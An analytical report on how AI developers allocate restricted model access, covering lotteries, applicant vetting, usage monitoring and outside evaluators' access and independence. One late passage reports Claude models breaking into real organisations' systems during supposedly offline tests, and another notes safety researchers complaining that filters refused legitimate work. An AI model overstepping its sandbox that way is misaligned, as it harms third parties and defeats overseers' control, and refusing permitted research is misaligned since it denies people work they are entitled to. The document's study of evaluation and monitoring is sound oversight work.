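Hospitals faced a similar choice when more Covid-19 patients volunteered for a treatment trial than it could take. *Advantages of Using Lotteries to Select Participants for High-Demand Covid-19 Treatment Trials* warns that without a clear method, local researchers may choose patients ad hoc. That could be unfair to those left out and make the trial less useful, for instance if the patients chosen were unlike those who would later need the drug. The paper proposes a lottery, weighted where possible.

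A lottery for a scarce drug can produce evidence about the drug's effects even outside a trial. White and Angus (2020), in *A Proposed Lottery System to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, suggested that each state hold a central lottery and record what happened to patients. If chance alone decides who gets a drug, later differences between winners and losers are probably due to the drug, whereas doctors may choose patients who were likely to do better anyway.

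### A weighted lottery for 30 places

Suppose a developer has 30 early-access places and 100 eligible applicants. Twenty of them run under-resourced services, such as rural hospitals, and the developer wants to give these twice the usual chance. If p is the chance of each of the other 80:

80 × p + 20 × 2p = 30

This makes p 25%, so each under-resourced service has a 50% chance. On average, 10 places go to under-resourced services and 20 to the others.

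A simple way to achieve this is to reserve 10 places for the 20 under-resourced services and draw the other 20 winners from the remaining 80 applicants. The chances are then exactly 50% and 25%. Giving each under-resourced service two tickets and drawing all 30 winners together would be less accurate, because a service's second ticket is worthless once it has won. The chances would be about 45% and 26%, and the split between the two groups would vary from draw to draw. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) also allows hospitals to reserve supplies instead of holding a weighted lottery.

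To compare this with other methods, suppose that 30 applicants would each produce 10 units of benefit and the other 70 would each produce two. Five of those 30 are under-resourced services. Suppose also that only two under-resourced services are fast enough to be among the first 30 in a queue, and that fast applicants are no better or worse than slow ones of the same kind.

| Method | Places for under-resourced services | Places for others | Expected benefit |
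|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by benefit, with perfect information | 5 | 25 | 300 |
| Queue | 2 | 28 | 134 |
| Lottery with equal chances | 6 | 24 | 132 |
| Weighted lottery | 10 | 20 | 130 |

The queue produces barely more benefit than the weighted lottery, but gives under-resourced services a fifth as many places. Giving these services twice the chance of the others, rather than an equal chance, reduces the total benefit by only two units. Ignoring benefit when allocating places loses far more, since a perfect ranking by benefit would produce more than twice as much as any of the other methods.

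No developer has perfect information, but a developer can beat a lottery without it. A random draw would pick nine of the 30 best applicants on average. A developer that picked 15 of them would produce 180 units. This assumes the developer is trying to find the best applicants. If it favours its biggest customers, it may do no better than the queue.

The developer could also combine the two methods. If it can confidently identify 12 of the best applicants, it could give them places and draw the other 18 winners from the remaining 88 applicants, for an expected benefit of about 185 units. Bond and colleagues recommend the same order for patients. In their example, a hospital that can treat 15 of 20 patients first treats the 10 with the clearest claims, then draws lots for the other five treatments.

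### Do lotteries suit AI access?

The main advantage of a lottery is that customers can't improve their chances by lobbying or threatening to take their business elsewhere, unless the developer breaks its own rules. UPMC, for example, made no exceptions for lower-risk patients who wanted to enter its antibody lottery. Customers could still lobby over the entry conditions and weights, so the developer should publish these before applications open. It should also allow only one entry per corporate group. Otherwise, a firm with ten subsidiaries could enter through each of them, much as well-off patients have joined several transplant waiting lists at once.

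A lottery would also provide the comparison group that Project Glasswing lacked. In the example, the developer could compare how quickly winners and losers repaired serious flaws. It should compare under-resourced services only with each other, because they are more likely to win and may also be slower at repairs. With 10 winners and 10 losers in that group, only a large difference would be convincing. The comparison would probably understate the benefit of access, since losers also gain when a winner repairs software they share. The developer could require all entrants to agree to report their repair times, as losers would otherwise have little reason to do so.

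The strongest objection to a lottery is that it may waste a short head start. About nine weeks passed between the start of Glasswing and the public launch of Fable 5. If a developer took four weeks to collect applications, nearly half of that time would be gone before anyone found a flaw. Separate draws like those for remdesivir would avoid the wait, though the developer might easily end up with 25 or 35 users instead of 30.

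Unused places also waste time. The developer can give winners two weeks to start and then pass any unused places to a reserve list. The organisations most likely to miss this deadline are the under-resourced ones that the weights were meant to help, so the developer should help them prepare before the draw, for example by providing a standard security review that their managers can approve in advance.

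An unlucky applicant can also keep losing in a lottery. If applicants had a 25% chance of winning in each of four rounds, about 32% of them would never win. A developer could increase an applicant's weight after each loss, giving them some credit for waiting, as a queue does.

People may also dislike lotteries. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Those who read about a lottery rated its appropriateness at 37 out of 100 on average, while those who read about a committee of doctors rated it at 61. The committee scored higher in every country. But the survey described the committee members as independent experts who didn't know any of the nurses. A developer choosing among its own customers lacks that independence, so its choices might be less popular than the committee's.

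Some places should not be allocated by lottery. If an applicant makes an operating system used by a billion people, it would be hard to defend leaving its access to chance. The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee rejected lotteries for a similar reason. A lottery makes more sense for hundreds of regional hospitals and town utilities that a developer has little basis for ranking.

For applicants like these, the developer should consider holding the draw before it vets anyone. Reviewers would then need to check only the 30 winners, and replacements for any that fail, instead of all 100 applicants. Firms with tidy paperwork would also gain no advantage from being quicker to vet. The risk is that a reviewer could undo the draw by failing a winner the developer didn't want, so the developer has to set the standard for passing before it knows who has won.

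## What vetting can show about an applicant

A developer vetting an organisation for access to a restricted model needs to know who the applicant is, whether it can do the work it describes, whether it can keep outsiders from using its access, and what it intends to do. An applicant can do well on some of these points and badly on others. A skilled security tester whose identity has been verified may be careless with passwords, and a firm with excellent security may employ someone who plans to sell stolen data. Intent matters most and is the hardest to check, so developers rely heavily on evidence about identity, competence and security.

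### Identity, competence, security and intent

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for people who want the company's cyber safeguards loosened, lists the evidence applicants need. Individuals prove their identity with a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and business registration number.

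Anthropic asks for proof of competence mainly from teams that want to run simulated attacks. Depending on the kind of team, it may accept professional certificates, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. This is fairly good evidence, because it takes real work to produce and Anthropic can often confirm it independently. But it favours people who work in the open over those whose employers keep their work secret.

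On security, an organisation must at least use multi-factor login and replace its API keys (the passwords that programs use) every seven days. Teams that simulate attacks also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself, for example by refusing to give access to an account with long-lived keys. For others, such as background checks, it has to rely on what the applicant says.

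Vetting provides weaker evidence of an applicant's intent than of anything else it checks. Applicants describe their work, and in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a liar could do both. Past conduct is more convincing, because someone who has reported flaws responsibly for ten years has had many chances to exploit them instead. But a beginner has no record, and a good record doesn't rule out a bribe or a grudge.

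Organisations are even harder to vet because their staff may not all want the same thing. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person who watches for them. Applicants must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse. These measures make an organisation more likely to catch a dishonest employee, but they don't reveal what any particular employee intends.

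### Why proof of identity is weak evidence of intent

Most criminals can get a passport, so an identity check may barely reduce the share of applicants who are malicious. Suppose that 98% of honest applicants can pass the check, and so can 80% of malicious ones, mostly with their own documents. If 10,000 honest people and 10 malicious ones applied, 9,800 of the honest applicants and 8 of the malicious ones would pass. The malicious share would fall only from about one in 1,000 to about one in 1,200.

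People who have given their real names have more to lose by breaking the rules, and an identity check lets the developer recognise someone it has already banned. The check also ties the rest of the evidence to the applicant, since a certificate proves nothing about them if it belongs to somebody else.

A security practitioner wrote in AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked them in the morning and Anthropic approved them for its programme that afternoon. They called the system "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification". Their intentions presumably hadn't changed during the day, but by the afternoon Anthropic knew whom to hold responsible.

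### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify themselves automatically with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). A small set of organisations could use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added tiers and began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can examine compiled software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter access list for Mythos Preview.

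OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That fits the automatic ID check better than the higher tiers. Willison pointed out that people who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate application form. By June, the factors OpenAI considered included an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which two fair-minded reviewers could easily judge differently.

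Vetting can't show how much good an applicant would do. That is reasonable to consider, but it is a question of allocation. OpenAI should tell rejected applicants whether they failed vetting or lost out in allocation, because otherwise they can't know whether OpenAI distrusts them or expects someone else to do more with the place.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access, the broadest, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks, for up to 75 users per organisation. Specialized Access, for up to 25, covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Applicants who qualify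 for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one.

### The programmes for biology

OpenAI's restricted biology models, GPT-Rosalind, are for organisations and academic labs. According to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*, access began with US business customers, and the organisations named in the rollout included Amgen and Moderna. By November, labs at US universities could also apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The lead researcher has to apply, and one lab's approval doesn't cover the rest of the university. OpenAI's separate *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use for defensive work such as disease surveillance.

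OpenAI's *Request access* gives three principles for judging applications: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, strong governance, and secure control over who can use the model. The person who applies also goes through a government ID check. Successful organisations get access to one of two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research has the more capable models for advanced biology.

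Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants and planned to admit more scientists, but it didn't specify what they would have to prove. An older Anthropic document describes how staff manually vetted users exempted from the company's filters. Staff assessed whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information.

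The table compares the four main programmes as the companies describe them. OpenAI's cyber programme may have changed since June.

| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber (June 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind (November 2026) | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program (December 2026) | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations with business agreements; labs at US universities | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Life scientists |
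| What the company checks | Identity, risk, intended use, contribution to security | Identity, research purpose, governance, security | Identity, type of work, security; for simulated attacks, also skills or track record | Not set out in the September announcement |
| What approval unlocks | GPT-5.5 with fewer interruptions; GPT-5.5-Cyber may need further approval | Models for everyday research or, after a stricter review, for advanced biology | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with cyber safeguards loosened by tier | Mythos with biology safeguards suited to professional research |
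| Monitoring and retention | No automatic exemption from data retention | No automatic exemption; stricter monitoring in the lower tier | Retention required, with some exemptions | 30 days' retention by default |
| Refusal and withdrawal | Approval not automatic; no appeal described | Decision notice gives the next step; no appeal described | Can reapply after seven days; Anthropic may narrow or end access over policy violations | Not set out in the September announcement |

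### Watching what users do

Developers can learn little about intent from an application, so they also have to watch what people do after approval. Anthropic keeps customers' data so that its staff can review requests that automated systems flag. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its most permissive models where it couldn't see how people used them, particularly on other companies' platforms.

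Monitoring works best when an account has a narrow purpose. If a hospital that joined to check its own software starts probing a stranger's network, the change should stand out. A firm that tests clients' systems probes other people's networks every day, so a dishonest employee there would be much harder to spot. So it makes sense for Anthropic to ask testing firms for more evidence when they apply.

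OpenAI's biology tiers show how monitoring can partly replace vetting. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery users get the weaker model. Research users have passed a further review, so OpenAI has more reason to trust them.

Data retention also puts off some honest applicants. A hospital may be unable to let an AI company store its patients' records, and a security team may not want anyone else to hold a list of its weaknesses. Anthropic exempts some organisations and is developing a system that would let customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

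### What the companies don't publish

Neither company reports on its programme pages how many people apply, how many it approves, how often it turns away honest applicants, or how many approved users later abuse their access. Outsiders can see in some detail what evidence Anthropic wants, but they can't tell how well its decisions separate honest applicants from dishonest ones.

Anthropic has also become less open about its reasons for refusal. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five: the nature of the applicant's work, difficulty confirming the applicant's identity, the country's legal environment, the applicant's customers, and the tier requested. A firm could be refused because a government might force it to hand over access, or because it mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. By early December, Anthropic had removed this list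 from the page. Better paperwork wouldn't overcome some of these objections, so a firm that doesn't know about them may reapply for months in vain.

Some secrecy is justified, since a malicious applicant with an exact list of warning signs could avoid showing them. But approval and error rates would do little to help an attacker, and the companies could publish them every few months.

### Honest refusals for each attacker stopped

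Even a good check can turn away many honest people. Suppose that 10,000 honest people and 10 attackers apply for access, and that the check rejects 15% of the honest applicants and 90% of the attackers. It stops nine of the ten attackers but also turns away 1,500 honest people, or about 167 for each attacker it stops.

More than 99% of the rejected applicants are honest, because far more honest people than malicious ones applied. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that someone is malicious. It would be unfair for a developer to warn other companies about everyone it had turned down.

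Whether the check is worth having depends on the harm an attacker would do and the good an honest user would do. It does more good than harm if:

9 × harm from one attacker > 1,500 × benefit from one honest user

So the check is justified if the harm an attacker would do is more than 167 times the good an honest user would do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would easily meet this condition, but one that finds minor flaws, which attackers could find just as well with public tools, might not.

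A second review could reduce the number of honest applicants turned away. Suppose that experienced staff re-examine all 1,509 rejections, correctly admit 1,200 of the honest applicants, and wrongly admit one of the nine attackers. The developer then turns away 300 honest people to stop eight attackers, or about 38 for each one. The second review is worthwhile if the 1,200 extra users do more good than the extra attacker does harm. At 20 minutes a case, it would take about 500 hours, or three months' work for one person, which is a small expense for a company that sells frontier models.

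Letting people reapply also helps honest applicants, but it is riskier. If each attempt were independent, only about 2% of honest applicants would fail twice, but an attacker who tried seven times would have a better than even chance of getting in. Real decisions aren't independent, because the same weak application will probably fail again. Still, a developer should keep a record of earlier attempts and check what has changed in each new application. Identity checks are very useful here because they make it harder for an attacker to reapply under another name.

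The result also depends heavily on how many attackers apply. If 100 applied instead of 10, the original check would turn away only about 17 honest people for each attacker stopped. Even the developer can't know how many attackers applied, since a rejected attacker may look much like a rejected beginner. It could estimate its errors by investigating a random sample of rejected applicants far more thoroughly than usual.

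Without such an estimate, a developer is likely to be too strict, because admitting an attacker may cause a public scandal, whereas turning away a researcher who would have found a serious flaw will probably go unnoticed.

### Who gets wrongly refused

An average rejection rate of 15% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 9,000 of the honest applicants work for established organisations and 1,000 work independently. If the check rejects 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, it still turns away 1,500 people, but an independent applicant is six times as likely to be rejected.

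Independent security researchers seem to face a disadvantage under Anthropic's rules. They can apply for Defense Access but not for the higher tiers, however strong their evidence. They also need an accepted ID, and Anthropic doesn't take photocopies, so a refugee waiting for new documents may not be able to apply.

Small firms have more options. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw, or with similar proof. Otherwise, it must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers, and provide recent evidence of client work. Without such proof, a consultant who works alone would fail for lack of a second tester, and a firm that two veterans founded six months ago would be too new.

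OpenAI's biology programmes favour large institutions more strongly. Its earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was only for select institutions with service agreements. The company acknowledged there that its ordinary safeguards could cause "high friction for some researchers". GPT-Rosalind still has no route for a biologist who is between jobs or works alone. Even in the less restricted biology programme, an organisation must have controls against dishonest insiders and agree to cover third parties' claims if it misuses its access. Amgen has lawyers and insurance for this, but a start-up with three employees may have neither and would struggle to divide sensitive duties among its staff.

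Being refused access hurts applicants in some fields more than others. Since September, anyone has been able to use Fable to look for software flaws, so a refused security researcher can still do a good deal of useful work. A refused biologist is worse off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using Fable for professional biology research and drug development, because the filters send many such requests to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic also charges for some blocked biology requests, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, so a biologist without approval may have to pay for both the block and the weaker model's answer.

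### The case for strict vetting

Some harms are so large that a developer should accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one attack. The harm from a biological weapon, for example, can't be undone. A scientist who is wrongly refused access loses something too, but can usually apply again or use another tool.

Requirements that seem petty can be hard to fake. Anyone can invent a security company in an afternoon, but showing a year-old registration takes planning well ahead. Requiring one excludes some honest new firms, but it probably excludes a larger share of sham ones.

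Starting with strict safeguards may get a model to the public sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that a very broad filter allowed the company to release Fable 5 while it worked on a more precise one. Waiting for the better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The same argument could justify strict vetting when a programme opens, but it gets weaker with time. A developer that relies on this argument should say when it will review the vetting rules, or they may become permanent.

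These arguments support strictness where the possible harm is greatest, and Anthropic's three tiers roughly follow that pattern. They are less convincing as a defence of excluding every individual from the higher tiers. Someone who works alone has no colleagues to notice misconduct, which is a reason for caution. But a developer could ask for other evidence, such as a long record of responsibly reported flaws, or for supervision by an established organisation. Some researchers would still be rejected, but the decision would rest on their own evidence.

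### Sharing results instead of access

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes a way to help people without trusting them with the model. It argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly, because a malicious user can steer it towards harm. The risk is much lower if users receive only a particular result, such as a security alert or a patch.

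Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking code, works like this:

1. The customer chooses a body of code to scan.
2. Mythos looks for flaws in the background.
3. The tool returns a list of flaws, with the type and severity of each, how confident the model is, and a suggested repair.
4. A person reviews each repair before it goes into the software.

Customers never write prompts for Mythos, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but not for products that let customers prompt it.

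Because the tool does one fixed job, a developer needs to know much less about each user. A small hospital doesn't have to prove that its staff could use Mythos safely and well. In the screening example, if 1,000 of the 1,500 wrongly refused applicants only wanted to check their own code, the tool could serve them all. That would leave 500 honest people without help, or about 56 for each attacker stopped.

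Some vetting is still necessary, because a list of flaws would also be useful to someone who scanned another organisation's code. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code the customer owns, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Ownership is easier to verify than intent, though anybody can copy an open-source project into their own account. The developer also has to vet the security companies that run the model for others, more carefully than it vets ordinary users, because a break-in at one company could affect all of that company's customers.

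Sharing results helps least when people can't say in advance what result they need. A tester who has to show that an attacker could get into a bank must be able to try different approaches, so a fixed tool that returns patches isn't enough. Anthropic's description of Claude Security rules out its use by researchers who study software they don't own. In August the tool was also available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Volunteers may benefit indirectly from a $35 million fund that gives credits to organisations working on open-source security.

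The method would be harder to apply to biology. A software patch is usually much less dangerous than an attack on the same flaw, so a tool can return the patch and withhold the attack. But in some biological research, the answer a scientist needs may be the same one a malicious user wants, and hiding the prompt wouldn't make that answer safer. A fixed tool also wouldn't be enough for outside evaluators, who have to question the model directly to find out what it can do.

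## Access for outside evaluators and safety researchers

Nearly all the people who benefit from outside evaluations have no access to the model being tested. If an evaluator discovers before launch that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer fixes the problem, the public is safer.

Access rules written for other applicants can exclude evaluators by accident. Nardo (2026) points out in *Model access for third-parties* that a safety research group with the best security in the world still wouldn't have qualified for Project Glasswing, because it doesn't run critical software. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats evaluators, who provide assurance about a model's safety, separately from governments and cyber defenders.

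Evaluators also have to be independent of the company that gives them access. Anthropic has far more at stake when an evaluator reports on Claude than when a hospital uses early access to look for flaws in its own software.

### The conflict of interest

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn of a conflict of interest when companies select their own auditors. Applied to unreleased models, the argument is:

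1. A bad result can cost the developer money, time and reputation.
2. The developer decides who tests its unreleased models, and can choose someone else next time.
3. Evaluators need access to those models to do their work.
4. So evaluators have a reason to go easy on the developer, and the developer has a reason to choose evaluators who will.
5. The public can't tell a lenient test from a safe model.
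6. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be.

Developers would much rather hear about a flaw from an evaluator than from a customer or a court, at least if it would soon be discovered anyway. They have more reason to avoid bad news about harms that take years to appear or that nobody could trace to one model.

Leniency can hurt evaluators too, since nobody would pay attention to an organisation known for approving everything. But evaluators seem to take care to stay on good terms with developers. In the discussion under Nardo's essay, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, described it as "not very adversarial with labs on an everyday level". The employee added that METR could have some kinds of access but didn't ask for them because it didn't currently need them. Another commenter thought evaluators had good reason to keep quiet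 about special access, so that other organisations wouldn't pester developers for the same.

The developer's choice of evaluator can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose one new model in five has a certain dangerous flaw, and evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there. If a thorough evaluator catches the flaw 80% of the time, a clean report from it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%. If a less thorough evaluator catches it only 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to only about 17%. A developer that wants a clean report will prefer the second evaluator, and the report will look the same to the public whichever evaluator wrote it.

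### Studying a model and using it

A safety researcher may want to study a model or use it as an assistant in other research. One reply to Nardo's essay drew this distinction, which affects almost everything the developer has to provide.

| | To study the model | To use it for other research |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The one the developer plans to release, and often one that doesn't refuse requests | The most capable one available |
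| Technical depth | Often fine-tuning or access to the model's internals | Usually just prompts and answers |
| Safeguards | The ability to switch them off and test them | Safeguards that don't block the research |
| Time | Enough before launch to design and repeat tests | As long as the research lasts |
| Computing | Enough for the planned tests | Potentially a great deal |
| Publication | Freedom to criticise the model | Freedom to publish the research |

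Bucknall and Trager's structured access gives researchers the least access that is sufficient for their project. This works well for studying models, where a small team can have deep access for a limited time and the main danger is that the team leaks something. Other research involves more people and more computing, though most of these researchers need no deeper technical access than an ordinary customer has.

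METR measures how much AI speeds up AI research, but Fable has filters that block some requests about AI research. A METR employee wrote in a discussion that always working under those filters would be "pretty bad" for such measurements. METR had said publicly that OpenAI removed the safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's evaluation before launch. Another reply in the discussion said that Apollo Research, also an evaluator, had no access to Fable without the AI research filters. Vetted-access programmes can loosen cyber and biology filters, but nobody in the discussion knew of one for AI research.

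Reports conflict on how much the filters hinder research. Nardo had not seen outside safety researchers complain about refusals, but several then complained in the replies. One said cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for their team's work on controlling AI systems, and another said Fable fairly often blocked research on strategy. Someone else said they had used about two million tokens studying the internals of small models without any trouble.

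### Access levels and the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. What is appropriate may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and the Code doesn't spell out what any of these means for access to a model. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

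| Level | What evaluators can do | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best practice | Send prompts, read the answers and the model's written reasoning, use a version that doesn't refuse, switch filters off | Topics left out of the training data, details of the safeguards, whether its own tests gave conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
| 2: state of the art | Also fine-tune the model and see the probability of each word and the filters' decisions | Also how it ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
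| 3: more innovative | Also read and change the model's internal numbers | Also its full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement about this. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and testing methods.

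Few documented tests have lasted that long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing times from evaluators' reports and system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Claude did much of the research for it, and a person spot-checked the results.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
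| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

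Many companies don't say how long evaluators had, so the typical time could be longer or shorter. But Charnock and colleagues also arrived at a figure of about a week from the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Access to GPT-5 came closest to the Code's standard, because METR received a first version four weeks before launch. For Opus 4.6, the British institute had 15% of the recommended time.

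A week is enough to try known attacks and run existing tests. Evaluators usually need longer to design a test for a new ability, or to find out whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test was broken. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch. Apollo decided not to give any formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. If it had written only that Apollo had early access, readers might have assumed that Apollo had found nothing wrong.

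Longer tests can delay a launch, and a developer may change the model so much in four weeks that the evaluator ends up testing the wrong version. A company that updates its models every few weeks can't hold back each update for a month. It could instead give evaluators continuous access to versions in development, so that they have their tests ready before the final version arrives.

### What evaluators learned from non-public material

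METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can miss when they see only the public version. Anthropic uses these reports to argue that its models are safe enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out.

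Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The withheld examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

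The non-public material changed METR's view of the monitoring but not its conclusion about the overall risk. The reason a model is safe matters for its successors. Good monitoring that would catch a model's misbehavior may also keep its successor safe, but safety that depends on limited capability could end with the next release.

The review is also evidence against the simplest version of the conflict-of-interest argument. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review. Outsiders still can't know whether a harsher review would have been published. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they saw the internal report but not the evidence behind it.

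METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic in May, judging that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public report.

Even preparing material for an evaluator can uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some of the relevant records. It noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and then found the fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic might have missed that case if it hadn't been preparing material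 for an outside evaluator. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators gained deeper access during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

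The publication terms also changed. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic couldn't veto METR's findings but could still require METR to redact some sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more material than the October review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the redacted material.

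In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgement that readers can't fully check.

Deeper access can make an evaluator's independence more important, because the public has to take more of the report on trust. One improvement would be to let a second body, such as a government safety institute, read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted details to rival developers.

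Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

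Gyges is right that METR lacks the power of a bank regulator, the comparison Anthropic's chief executive had drawn. METR can't stop a launch, but it has used its reviews to tell the public things that Anthropic's own report doesn't. The criticism of METR's social ties is harder to answer. Under Anthropic's definition of independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That definition doesn't cover friendships, and a team that works on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices depends on it operationally to some extent. A fixed-term contract that required a public explanation if access ended early would at least make it harder to punish a critical report.

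OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Both companies use METR, which makes it less dependent on either one, but any blind spots in its methods could affect the assessment of both.

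### Programmes for other researchers

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. A backlog of applications, rather than deliberate favouritism, may explain some of this. The evidence came from informal discussions among people who already did this kind of research, so it doesn't show how common the problem was and leaves out anyone the difficulties had put off entirely.

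A comment under Nardo's essay supports the impression. It recalls that around 2023 OpenAI gave outside researchers the raw version of GPT-4 quite freely, and that they could get it by sending a message on Slack. Such an arrangement helps only people who know whom to message.

In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI later invited safety and security researchers to apply to use its next frontier models before release. Researchers could build new tests for dangerous abilities, or demonstrate under controlled conditions how a model might cause serious harm. The programme supplemented OpenAI's formal testing. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

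Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives successful applicants up to $20,000 in credits to spend over six months, but only on the standard models. Anthropic reserves non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Researchers who try to break the model's safeguards get no exemption from the company's usage policy, so they could lose their accounts. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual reply, which was one of the complaints researchers made in 2024.

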